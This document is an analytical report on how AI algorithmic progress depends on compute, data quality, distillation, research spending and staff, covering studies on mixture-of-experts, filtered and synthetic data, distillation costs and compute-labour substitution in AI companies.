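*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, describes two studies that measured mixture-of-experts models at larger scales. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates disagree considerably, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale. But both studies found that the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2.

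If the right figure at 2023 compute were 7, their total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97 per cent of that total on a log scale. This would close most of the gap with the statistical estimate. It would also mean that scale dependence is not limited to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

Both sets of training experiments cover only pre-training. Much recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows. In this stage, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale. A model must solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce its successes, so a very weak model has nothing to learn from. Some studies have found that small models stop improving much earlier than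 large ones.

This is suggestive, but nobody has measured the gain from reinforcement learning at each compute level, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, so its effect depends on the earlier stages and their data. Its most important benefit may be better performance on problems unlike those in training, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure this. An estimate for pre-training therefore cannot show how much of today's overall progress depends on scale.

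### Using an improvement and finding it

Researchers may not need large training runs to discover a method, even if it delivers its full benefit only in such runs. This distinction matters because discovery depends on experimental compute, while the full benefit depends on training compute.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, claims that the largest advances needed "large amounts of compute to develop and validate". Figures in the paper they wrote together make this doubtful for the Transformer. The original models used between 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and they matched or beat competing models that used at least 20 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 20 million times as much compute as the larger of these runs. The Transformer's advantage has probably grown enormously since 2017, but its inventors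 could demonstrate it with far less compute than today's models use.

Even smaller experiments can show that a method will scale well. Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference in scaling slope between LSTMs and Transformers in final experiments that took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Researchers can therefore recognise a promising trend by testing a method at several small sizes, even if it offers little at any of them.

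This approach has limits. Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had succeeded, while a researcher looking for the next one may have thousands of candidates. Kaplan and his colleagues also drew the wrong conclusion from small runs about how to divide compute between model size and data. And researchers may never retest a method that makes small models worse. For these reasons, Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could make scale-dependent improvements harder to discover as well as to use.

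Josephson reports researcher Tom Davidson's objection that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs take place near the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced H100 AI chips. These experiments may be big enough to show which methods will scale and still cost far less than a full training run. If so, discovering better algorithms requires plenty of compute for medium-sized experiments.

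More compute could also make discoveries easier because the differences between methods would be more obvious. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built version would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at current scales, so researchers would need less skill or patience to notice the advantage. In a tiny experiment, poorly chosen settings could hide it.

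### Did growing compute steer the search?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large scales, but suggest that this may be due to directed technical change, meaning that researchers looked for large-scale methods because compute was growing. If so, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show which methods researchers chose to develop, but provide little evidence about which methods they could have found. Slow progress at 10^16 FLOP might mean that few improvements exist at that scale, or that few people have looked for them.

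Compute growth could have influenced algorithmic progress even if nobody was planning for today's budgets. The Transformer's inventors were working on translation, with training runs that would now count as tiny. But once budgets grew, developers had reason to keep the methods that still worked at larger scale and drop the rest. A method that saved half the compute in small models but nothing in large ones would have disappeared from frontier models. Studies that choose their examples from successful models would then find mostly methods that work well at scale. Josephson says his team deliberately selected methods that appeared repeatedly across well-known model families.

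The two explanations predict different responses to a lasting freeze in compute. If small-scale improvements are scarce, progress would stay slow because researchers would already have found most of what their compute allows. If researchers have neglected these improvements, progress would slow at first and then partly recover as they began to look for them.

Forethought also raises the possibility that each level of compute makes a different set of improvements available. If so, progress at 10^16 or 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to what researchers could find with a fixed budget of, say, 10^27 FLOP. More or fewer improvements might be available at that budget than at smaller ones, so the past rate of progress at small scale would be neither an upper nor a lower limit on progress if compute stopped growing.

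To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how much effort went into methods for each scale, including failed attempts, but published papers mostly report successes. A more direct test would be to give similar research teams different limits on the size of their training runs, let them search for better methods for a year, and compare those methods at several scales. If the teams with low limits found methods that worked especially well in small models, that would suggest that the growth of compute has shaped the direction of research.

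## Data and distillation as sources of efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure how much developers gain from better text. Some researchers think better data produced most of what analysts call algorithmic progress. If so, the role of compute depends on how developers obtained the data. A developer can filter web pages with a small classifier, pay experts to write examples, or have a large model produce training material for a smaller one. Only the last method depends directly on the compute used to train earlier models.

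### The case for data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). The two models have nearly the same design and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better on tests. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was more plentiful and much closer to the skills that tests measure. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he can tell.

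This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because training on more data also takes more compute. Millidge calls his own case "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing it properly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained combinations of them with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains pages linked by Reddit users. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier selected from a much larger web collection. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

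At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. But the gains overlap, so changing both data and recipe gave a gain of only about 15 over the six years (1.57-fold a year), rather than the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

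The result conflicts less with the training experiments described earlier than it seems to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and they looked for the best balance of model size and data for every combination. Their comparison therefore leaves out the two changes to which Gundlach and colleagues attributed most progress. Their runs were also too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. They also suspect that filtering helps small models more than large ones, which are harmed less by poor text. Data quality was probably the main source of efficiency in small models after 2019, but these experiments can't show how much it contributed at the frontier.

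### Changing only the data

In *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers build the best dataset they can for a training recipe that is fixed at each scale. The main measure runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers on 22 tasks. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Dataset | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 |
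| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 |

The model trained on DCLM-Baseline used half as many tokens as the one trained on FineWeb-Edu and still did better, so the better dataset cut the compute needed for the same performance by more than half. FineWeb-Edu was already carefully filtered, so the gain over unfiltered text would be larger.

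The filter behind DCLM-Baseline is a simple classifier that keeps the tenth of pages most similar to a set of good examples. The choice of examples changed the score a great deal, from 35.7 with Wikipedia articles to 41.0 with answered instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. This was hard to predict, as was the finding that adding sources such as Wikipedia and books helped models trained on weaker datasets but made the one trained on DCLM-Baseline worse. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains, because scores on two major tests didn't fall after the researchers removed matching questions from the training text.

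*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), another set of controlled comparisons, warns that the ranking of datasets could change with a different model design, training procedure or way of splitting text into tokens. DCLM-Baseline also did less well on mathematics and code.

These experiments show that better data raise efficiency, but they don't show what caused the data to improve. The need for repeated trials gives some support to the input-driven reading, because trials require experimental compute. But the trials were small. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/85,000 of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, so a cap on the largest runs would barely affect this kind of research. Patel and Han also point out that filtering depends on a finite stock of web text, so these gains could run out even if compute keeps growing.

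### How a large model makes a small one efficient

In ordinary training, a language model sees a passage and learns to predict the one token that actually came next. Distillation gives it more information:

1. A developer trains a large model, the teacher, or obtains access to one.
2. The teacher reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce all these probabilities.

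*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the extra information in a teacher model's predictions with a sentence containing "the beginning of a beautiful" and a missing word. The teacher gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", but also gives some probability to "future", "story" and "world". An ordinary training example would show the student model only one of these words.

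The teacher can also write text, which developers call synthetic data, for the student to train on. Many people call this distillation too, although the student trains only on the text and not on the teacher's probabilities for each word. The teacher may write from scratch or rephrase existing pages, for example as questions and answers.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports large gains from rephrasing. A model with 8 billion parameters needed 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. That is a 7.7-fold reduction in tokens, though DatologyAI was testing its own product and had filtered the pages for quality before rephrasing them. The reduction was 2.7-fold compared with an existing synthetic dataset.

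Rephrasing doesn't seem to depend much on a very capable teacher. DatologyAI found that rephrasers with 8 billion parameters were only slightly better than those with 3 billion. But training even a 3-billion-parameter rephraser on a trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 16 times as much as the efficient 23-billion-token run. The method saves compute overall only if the rephraser already exists or helps to train many models.

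### DistilBERT

DistilBERT is an early and much-cited example of distillation. Its teacher was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Sanh and colleagues report that DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's score on a collection of language tests with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Anson Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that DistilBERT needed only 3 per cent of BERT's training compute, a thirty- to fortyfold reduction.

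The 3 per cent figure may come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT, rather than with BERT itself. Sanh and colleagues report about 720 chip-hours for DistilBERT but give no training compute for BERT. They compare their run with RoBERTa's, which took 24,576 chip-hours on similar hardware, and DistilBERT's share of that is 2.9 per cent.

Besides learning from BERT's output probabilities, DistilBERT reused some of BERT's training directly. Sanh and colleagues initialized it with the weights from every second layer of BERT, and its score fell by 3.7 points when they used random weights instead.

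Distillation methods have improved as well. *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) reports a student model that scored 81.3 on the paper's tests, against 78.5 for DistilBERT. Training it took 58 hours on chips about twice as fast as DistilBERT's, or roughly a sixth of the compute. This gain is closer to what people usually mean by algorithmic progress, because both students learned from BERT-type teachers.

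### Counting the teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full cost of distillation:

total compute ≈ 3 × F_S × D_S + F_T × D_S + 3 × F_T × D_T

F_S and F_T are the numbers of operations the student and teacher need to process one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to produce probabilities for the student, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Efficiency estimates usually include only the first term.

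In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the distillation data at around 4 billion tokens. On the MATH mathematics test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 93.9 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent for R1.

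Suppose this student took 10^24 FLOP to train before distillation, and treat the two scores as equal. R1 uses only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate 4 billion tokens, and training the student on them takes a similar amount, so both are negligible. The apparent gain depends almost entirely on how much of R1's training compute the analyst counts toward the student's total.

| Share of R1's training charged to the student | Student's total compute | Gain over R1 |
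|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 |
| One tenth | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| One half | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| All | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.8 |

If a student like this appeared a year after its teacher, the usual method would show fourfold annual progress because it leaves out the teacher's compute. Including all of that compute would show no progress. The same omission can inflate the catch-up estimates described earlier.

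The gain also depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same student scored 59.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8. Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on particular tests.

Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is worthwhile. If a developer needs only one student and has to train the teacher too, ordinary training always produces a better student for the same total compute. Distillation produces a better student only when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and only up to a certain training budget for the student. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too weak to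 imitate it.

These results are the most direct support so far for the input-driven reading. Compute spent on one model reduces the compute that later models need, and the experiments varied the teacher while keeping the student's design and training budget fixed. A freeze wouldn't remove this effect immediately, because developers could keep distilling the teachers they already had. However, Ho notes that distillation mainly makes existing capabilities cheaper and doesn't extend the frontier.

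Some newer forms of distillation need no larger teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding software, trained its Composer 2.5 model. Cursor added a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's input, then trained the same model to respond that way without the hint. The article also cites a developer whose distillation took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. A teacher can correct every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole attempt. Self-distillation uses no larger model whose compute could be left out of the total, so more of the measured saving is a real improvement in method.

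### Learning from use and practice

Data from users is probably the closest thing in AI to Arrow's learning as a by-product of production. When people use a model, its developer can record which answers they accept, correct or abandon, and train the next version on those records. Efficiency would then depend partly on the compute used to serve customers, which is separate from training and experimental compute. The effect could also reinforce itself, since a better model attracts more users, who supply more data.

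The estimates of algorithmic progress described so far don't separate this effect from other improvements. A developer could measure it by training two copies of a model with equal compute, one with user records and one without, and repeating the comparison with different amounts of data. If each doubling of use brought a similar saving, the result would be an experience curve like the one Wright found.

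Purpose-built training environments let a model practise before anyone uses it. Millidge describes detailed copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, along with simulated browsers and file systems, in which models attempt tasks. Developers also collect recordings of people doing the same work. The model literally learns by doing, but someone has to choose to pay for the environment. This makes it closer to research spending in Jones's model than to learning in Arrow's model, which is a by-product of production.

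The evidence that environments improve models is mostly indirect. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. They probably wouldn't spend that much unless they expected a benefit, which fits the expectation-driven reading. If the data does improve models, the spending also fits the input-driven reading, with money spent on data as the input. Millidge thinks this spending is plausibly growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to be sure. If he is right, historical trends can't separate the effects of data spending from those of compute spending.

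### Five kinds of progress

Steve Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tries to sort these improvements out. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly, so his numbers are rough guesses.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Transformer, Chinchilla scaling, better training methods | Large for the Transformer, then probably under 10x since 2018 |
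| Longer inputs | Storing earlier text in less memory | Important, but hard to quantify |
| Fitting software to hardware | FlashAttention | Perhaps 3x to 20x for a given setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but hard to quantify |
| New methods and abilities | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes checks the scheme against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training it cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, learning algorithms 5 and better use of hardware 2.5. He chose these factors to fit the total, so the fit isn't evidence for the scheme. But his guess for data is reasonably close to the 12-fold gain that Patel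 and Han measured over a similar period. On his numbers, data provided about 45 per cent of the gain that didn't come from cheaper hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale, which would make it the largest single source of that gain.

Byrnes also notes that better training data do little to reduce loss on a fixed body of text. Ho and colleagues used such losses to estimate the threefold annual rate they reported in 2024. Data quality is therefore a better explanation for the faster rates that analysts have since found with tests of skill than for the threefold rate.

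Readers objected to the division itself. One argued that reinforcement learning does raise efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. The reader also doubted that data and algorithms can be separated here, because practice problems with checkable answers were little use until developers had a method for training models on them. This doubt seems right, and the same problem arose in dividing credit between the Transformer and compute.

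Another reader thought Byrnes had underestimated algorithms, and pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on one test. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books as the later models' data. The comparison can't show whether methods or data explain the difference, because DeepMind may have had better methods as well as better data.

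The disagreement about distillation matters more for the causal question. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. The first reader objected that inventing distillation should bring only a single jump, after which small models improve no faster than their teachers. Byrnes answered with a hypothetical example in which a student of an older Claude model needs 100 billion parameters to reach a given quality, while a student of a newer one needs 40 billion. A better teacher therefore lets a smaller student reach the same quality, even if the distillation method never changes. If he is right, part of the efficiency growth in small models will last only as long as developers keep improving the largest ones.

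## Experiments and researchers inside AI companies

The strongest models come from a handful of companies that publish little about their methods, but their spending is easier to find out. Their accounts give some idea of how they divide computing budgets between final training runs and everything else, and roughly how many people they employ. These accounts show how much compute the companies think research needs, but they are a poor guide to how much algorithmic progress that compute produces.

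### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The estimate starts from figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included $3 billion for compute to train models and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread a larger cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, which brought the total to $5 billion. Without this adjustment, the share of final runs would be about 12 per cent instead of 10.

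Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs cost. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, which it thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges give a total of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so other R&D probably took most of the compute even if the details are badly wrong. But the split may have changed since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its 2024 total.

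*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counted the chip-hours that went into Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

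| Developer | Period or project | R&D compute | Share used by final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on the cost of one video model, which Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. They had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs because those companies can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

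The shares measure spending or chip-hours, not the number of operations. Chips perform fewer operations per hour during research because they sit idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, a 90 per cent share of spending would be an 82 per cent share of operations. Low utilisation would therefore make the gap between development and final runs smaller when measured in operations, not larger as Morrison and colleagues claim.

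Not all of the remaining compute goes to experiments. At OpenAI, some also went to synthetic data and to models that the company never released. The Olmo figures exclude synthetic data, which took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip.

### Why a large share is weak evidence

A company that spends nine times as much on other R&D as on its final training runs must expect a lot from that R&D. If its managers allocate money well, moving a dollar from experiments to the final run would not improve the result. Companies would be unlikely to keep spending billions of dollars on experiments that taught them nothing, so it is hard to believe that researchers could manage with pen and paper, as they do in the ideas world.

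But spending reflects what managers expect, which may differ from what they get. Two companies could each devote 90 per cent of their R&D compute to experiments and have identical accounts, even if one discovered a method that halves the compute needed for training and the other confirmed that its existing settings were fine.

Some trials also help developers prepare for a final run. These "derisking runs", as Epoch AI calls them, can prevent an expensive failure without improving the algorithm. The more a company plans to spend on the final run, the more it should be willing to spend on derisking. Experimental compute could therefore grow because companies expect large returns from their final runs, even if the experiments contribute little to algorithmic progress.

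The share of compute that goes to development can also rise when developers add training stages, as in the Olmo project. Development took about 50 per cent of the compute in the group's earlier work, which focused on pre-training, and 82 per cent for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, now at least six, each of which needs its own search for good data and settings. Development took 68.5 per cent of the compute in pre-training, 97.5 per cent in mid-training, where the model trains further on carefully selected data, and more than 90 per cent in every later stage. A developer that adds a stage will use more compute for experiments whether or not each experiment becomes more useful.

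### Replacing compute with researchers

The effect of a compute shortage also depends on whether companies could make up for lost compute by hiring more researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If a company uses 2 per cent more compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, the elasticity is 2.

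Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements. Taxis and drivers are almost perfect complements, with an elasticity near zero, because a second driver can't do much without a second car. A standard formula for combining two equally important inputs is:

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is research compute and L is the number of researchers. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table starts from a team with one unit of each input and a research effort of 1.

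| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with a quarter of the compute | Effort with ten times the staff | Staff needed to make up for losing three quarters of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.8 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 4 times as many |
| 2.58 | 0.58 | 4.6 | 2.1 times as many |

If researchers and compute were strong substitutes, a company could respond to a chip shortage by doubling its research staff, but if they were strong complements, the extra researchers would soon run out of experiments to work on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

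### The same data, opposite answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

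They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the amount of research it wants to do. The formula above then implies:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute, so σ is the slope of a line. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated slope was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

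Whitfill and Wu also estimated the version described earlier, which uses the number of frontier-sized experiments, or research compute divided by training compute. Compute gets cheaper every year, but frontier experiments get bigger. If the price of compute falls by a quarter while frontier runs grow fourfold, a frontier-sized experiment costs three times as much. Wages rose more slowly than the price of these experiments, yet companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. When inputs are complements, companies spend a larger share on the one whose relative price is rising. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

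The two researchers urge caution because they don't know which version is right. The version with ordinary compute uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and it did so completely. They also warn that the data cover only four companies and rely on a good deal of guesswork about wages and chips. Causation could also run the other way, for example if researchers who make better use of compute are paid more. Both researchers also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

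The least reliable figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute outside final training runs that year was about nine times the compute in them. The figures may differ because OpenAI's category of training compute covers much more than final runs. Epoch AI notes that the reported categories aren't entirely clear.

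Using the wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, because otherwise the error would shift every observation equally. The ratio probably did change. At the Allen Institute for AI, development compute rose from about the same as the compute used in final runs to nearly five times as much.

The problem is worse for frontier-sized experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the regression measures only how headcount varies with relative prices among observations with the same training compute.

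The finding that compute and staff are substitutes is also less secure than the small standard error suggests. Using only the years from 2020 lowers the elasticity to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently instead lowers it to 0.89, which would make compute and staff complements, although the paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar.

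Neither regression includes a measure of algorithmic progress. Like the spending shares, the regressions rely on companies' purchases as evidence of how research works, so they can't be used to test whether compute produced any discoveries.

Another argument against strong complementarity is that companies keep buying compute even though compute per researcher has already grown by orders of magnitude. If compute and researchers were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should have made additional compute nearly useless by now. The argument is much weaker if progress depends on the number of frontier-sized experiments rather than total compute, because companies may not be able to run more of those per researcher than they used to.

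### How much compute past innovations used

Research papers offer more direct evidence on whether good experiments need to be large. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including some inherited from earlier models. For each one, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated the total compute used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

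| Innovation | What it does | Compute used in the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 |
| AdamW | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic network design | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in the network stable | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention | Runs the same calculation faster | 6.2 × 10^20 |
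| ZeRO | Divides training among many chips | Negligible |

These are small amounts by current standards. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its top speed, the arithmetic for all the experiments in the Transformer paper would cost about $90, and for those in the FlashAttention paper about $1,400.

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute. Many of these were better ways of performing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check the result. But they sometimes needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Barnett estimates that the ZeRO team used machines about as fast as 50 H100s.

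Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half used no more total compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half used hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Some of the innovations that exceeded these limits might also have been possible under a cap, because researchers could have run limited hardware for longer or designed experiments that used less compute.

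His count could also greatly understate how much compute research takes. Published papers leave out most failures. If researchers tried a hundred ideas for every one they published, and each took similar compute, an innovation would require a hundred times as much compute as the published idea alone. Some innovations also needed larger tests later, before a developer would risk using them in an expensive training run. Failures and later tests may use much of OpenAI's research compute, though its own innovations could also take far more compute than published ones. Barnett's list excludes secret methods and everything developers do after pre-training.

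The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few probably contributed most of the gain. Barnett recommends that future work compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain. The Transformer, at least, took little compute to develop and produced a very large gain.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). This was faster than the price of compute fell, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP, and even a fairly loose cap on compute could begin to restrict such work.

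On a logarithmic scale, growth of 2.5-fold a year is roughly 60 per cent as fast as Epoch AI's 4.4-fold growth in training compute. If experiments had to match the frontier, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, they should have grown as fast as training compute. If the size of the frontier made no difference, they would have had no obvious need to grow. The published record falls between these extremes, but it reflects only what researchers used, and they may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips.

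### What additional researchers contribute

Staff numbers have grown alongside compute, so some of the progress credited to experiments may come from hiring. Ho and Whitfill include both inputs in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In a calculation based on AI company data, research compute grows about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold (1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 in logarithmic terms). The calculation gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research and staff one third.

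Growth in research effort is then 0.67 × 1.3 from compute plus 0.33 × 0.85 from staff, or 1.15 in total. Compute accounts for about three quarters of this growth. The implied return to research is 0.96. Under the idea production function, efficiency would eventually grow 1.3-fold a year if only staff grew, and 2.3-fold a year if only compute grew.

The weights matter even more for predictions about automated research. If AI systems replaced human researchers but still needed the same scarce compute for experiments, only the third of research effort that comes from labour would grow as AI improved. The effective return would fall from 0.96 to about 0.3, too low for progress to accelerate on its own.

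Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which agrees with the weight Ho and Whitfill give to staff. But using fixed weights means assuming that managers choose the cheapest mix of inputs and that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu's main estimates of the elasticity are either far above 1 or close to zero. If it is not 1, the weights will change as companies add more of one input than the other.

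The staff data may be too crude to separate the effects of hiring and compute. PitchBook counts salespeople and researchers together, so Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the ratio between the two stayed constant. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of three AI companies, but can't separate Anthropic's staffing costs from its other expenses. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report researchers and engineers separately and by seniority. With such data, analysts could check whether a few experienced people contribute more than a large increase in headcount.

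### Researchers' own estimates

AI researchers have views on how much compute matters, but few explain how they reached their estimates. The strongest claim is that algorithmic progress itself comes from compute. In an online debate about Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image classifiers, one participant argued that dividing past gains between compute and algorithms can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. On this view, researchers use compute to find better algorithms by trial and error, and often can't show that a good idea works until years later, when somebody has enough compute. The participant gave the example of shortcut connections, which let information skip layers of a network and existed by the late 1980s, long before researchers could take full advantage of them.

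Another participant replied that researchers mostly learn from many small runs and usually know how a method will perform before they use it in a large one. Both may be right, since a ban on very large runs would still allow small experiments.

In a separate discussion, a researcher guessed that a company with the same staff but only a fifth of its compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. This implies that progress slows by about 0.43 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in compute. If AI systems did all the research, cutting compute to a fifth would slow progress by a factor of about 3.5, because the AI researchers would need compute too.

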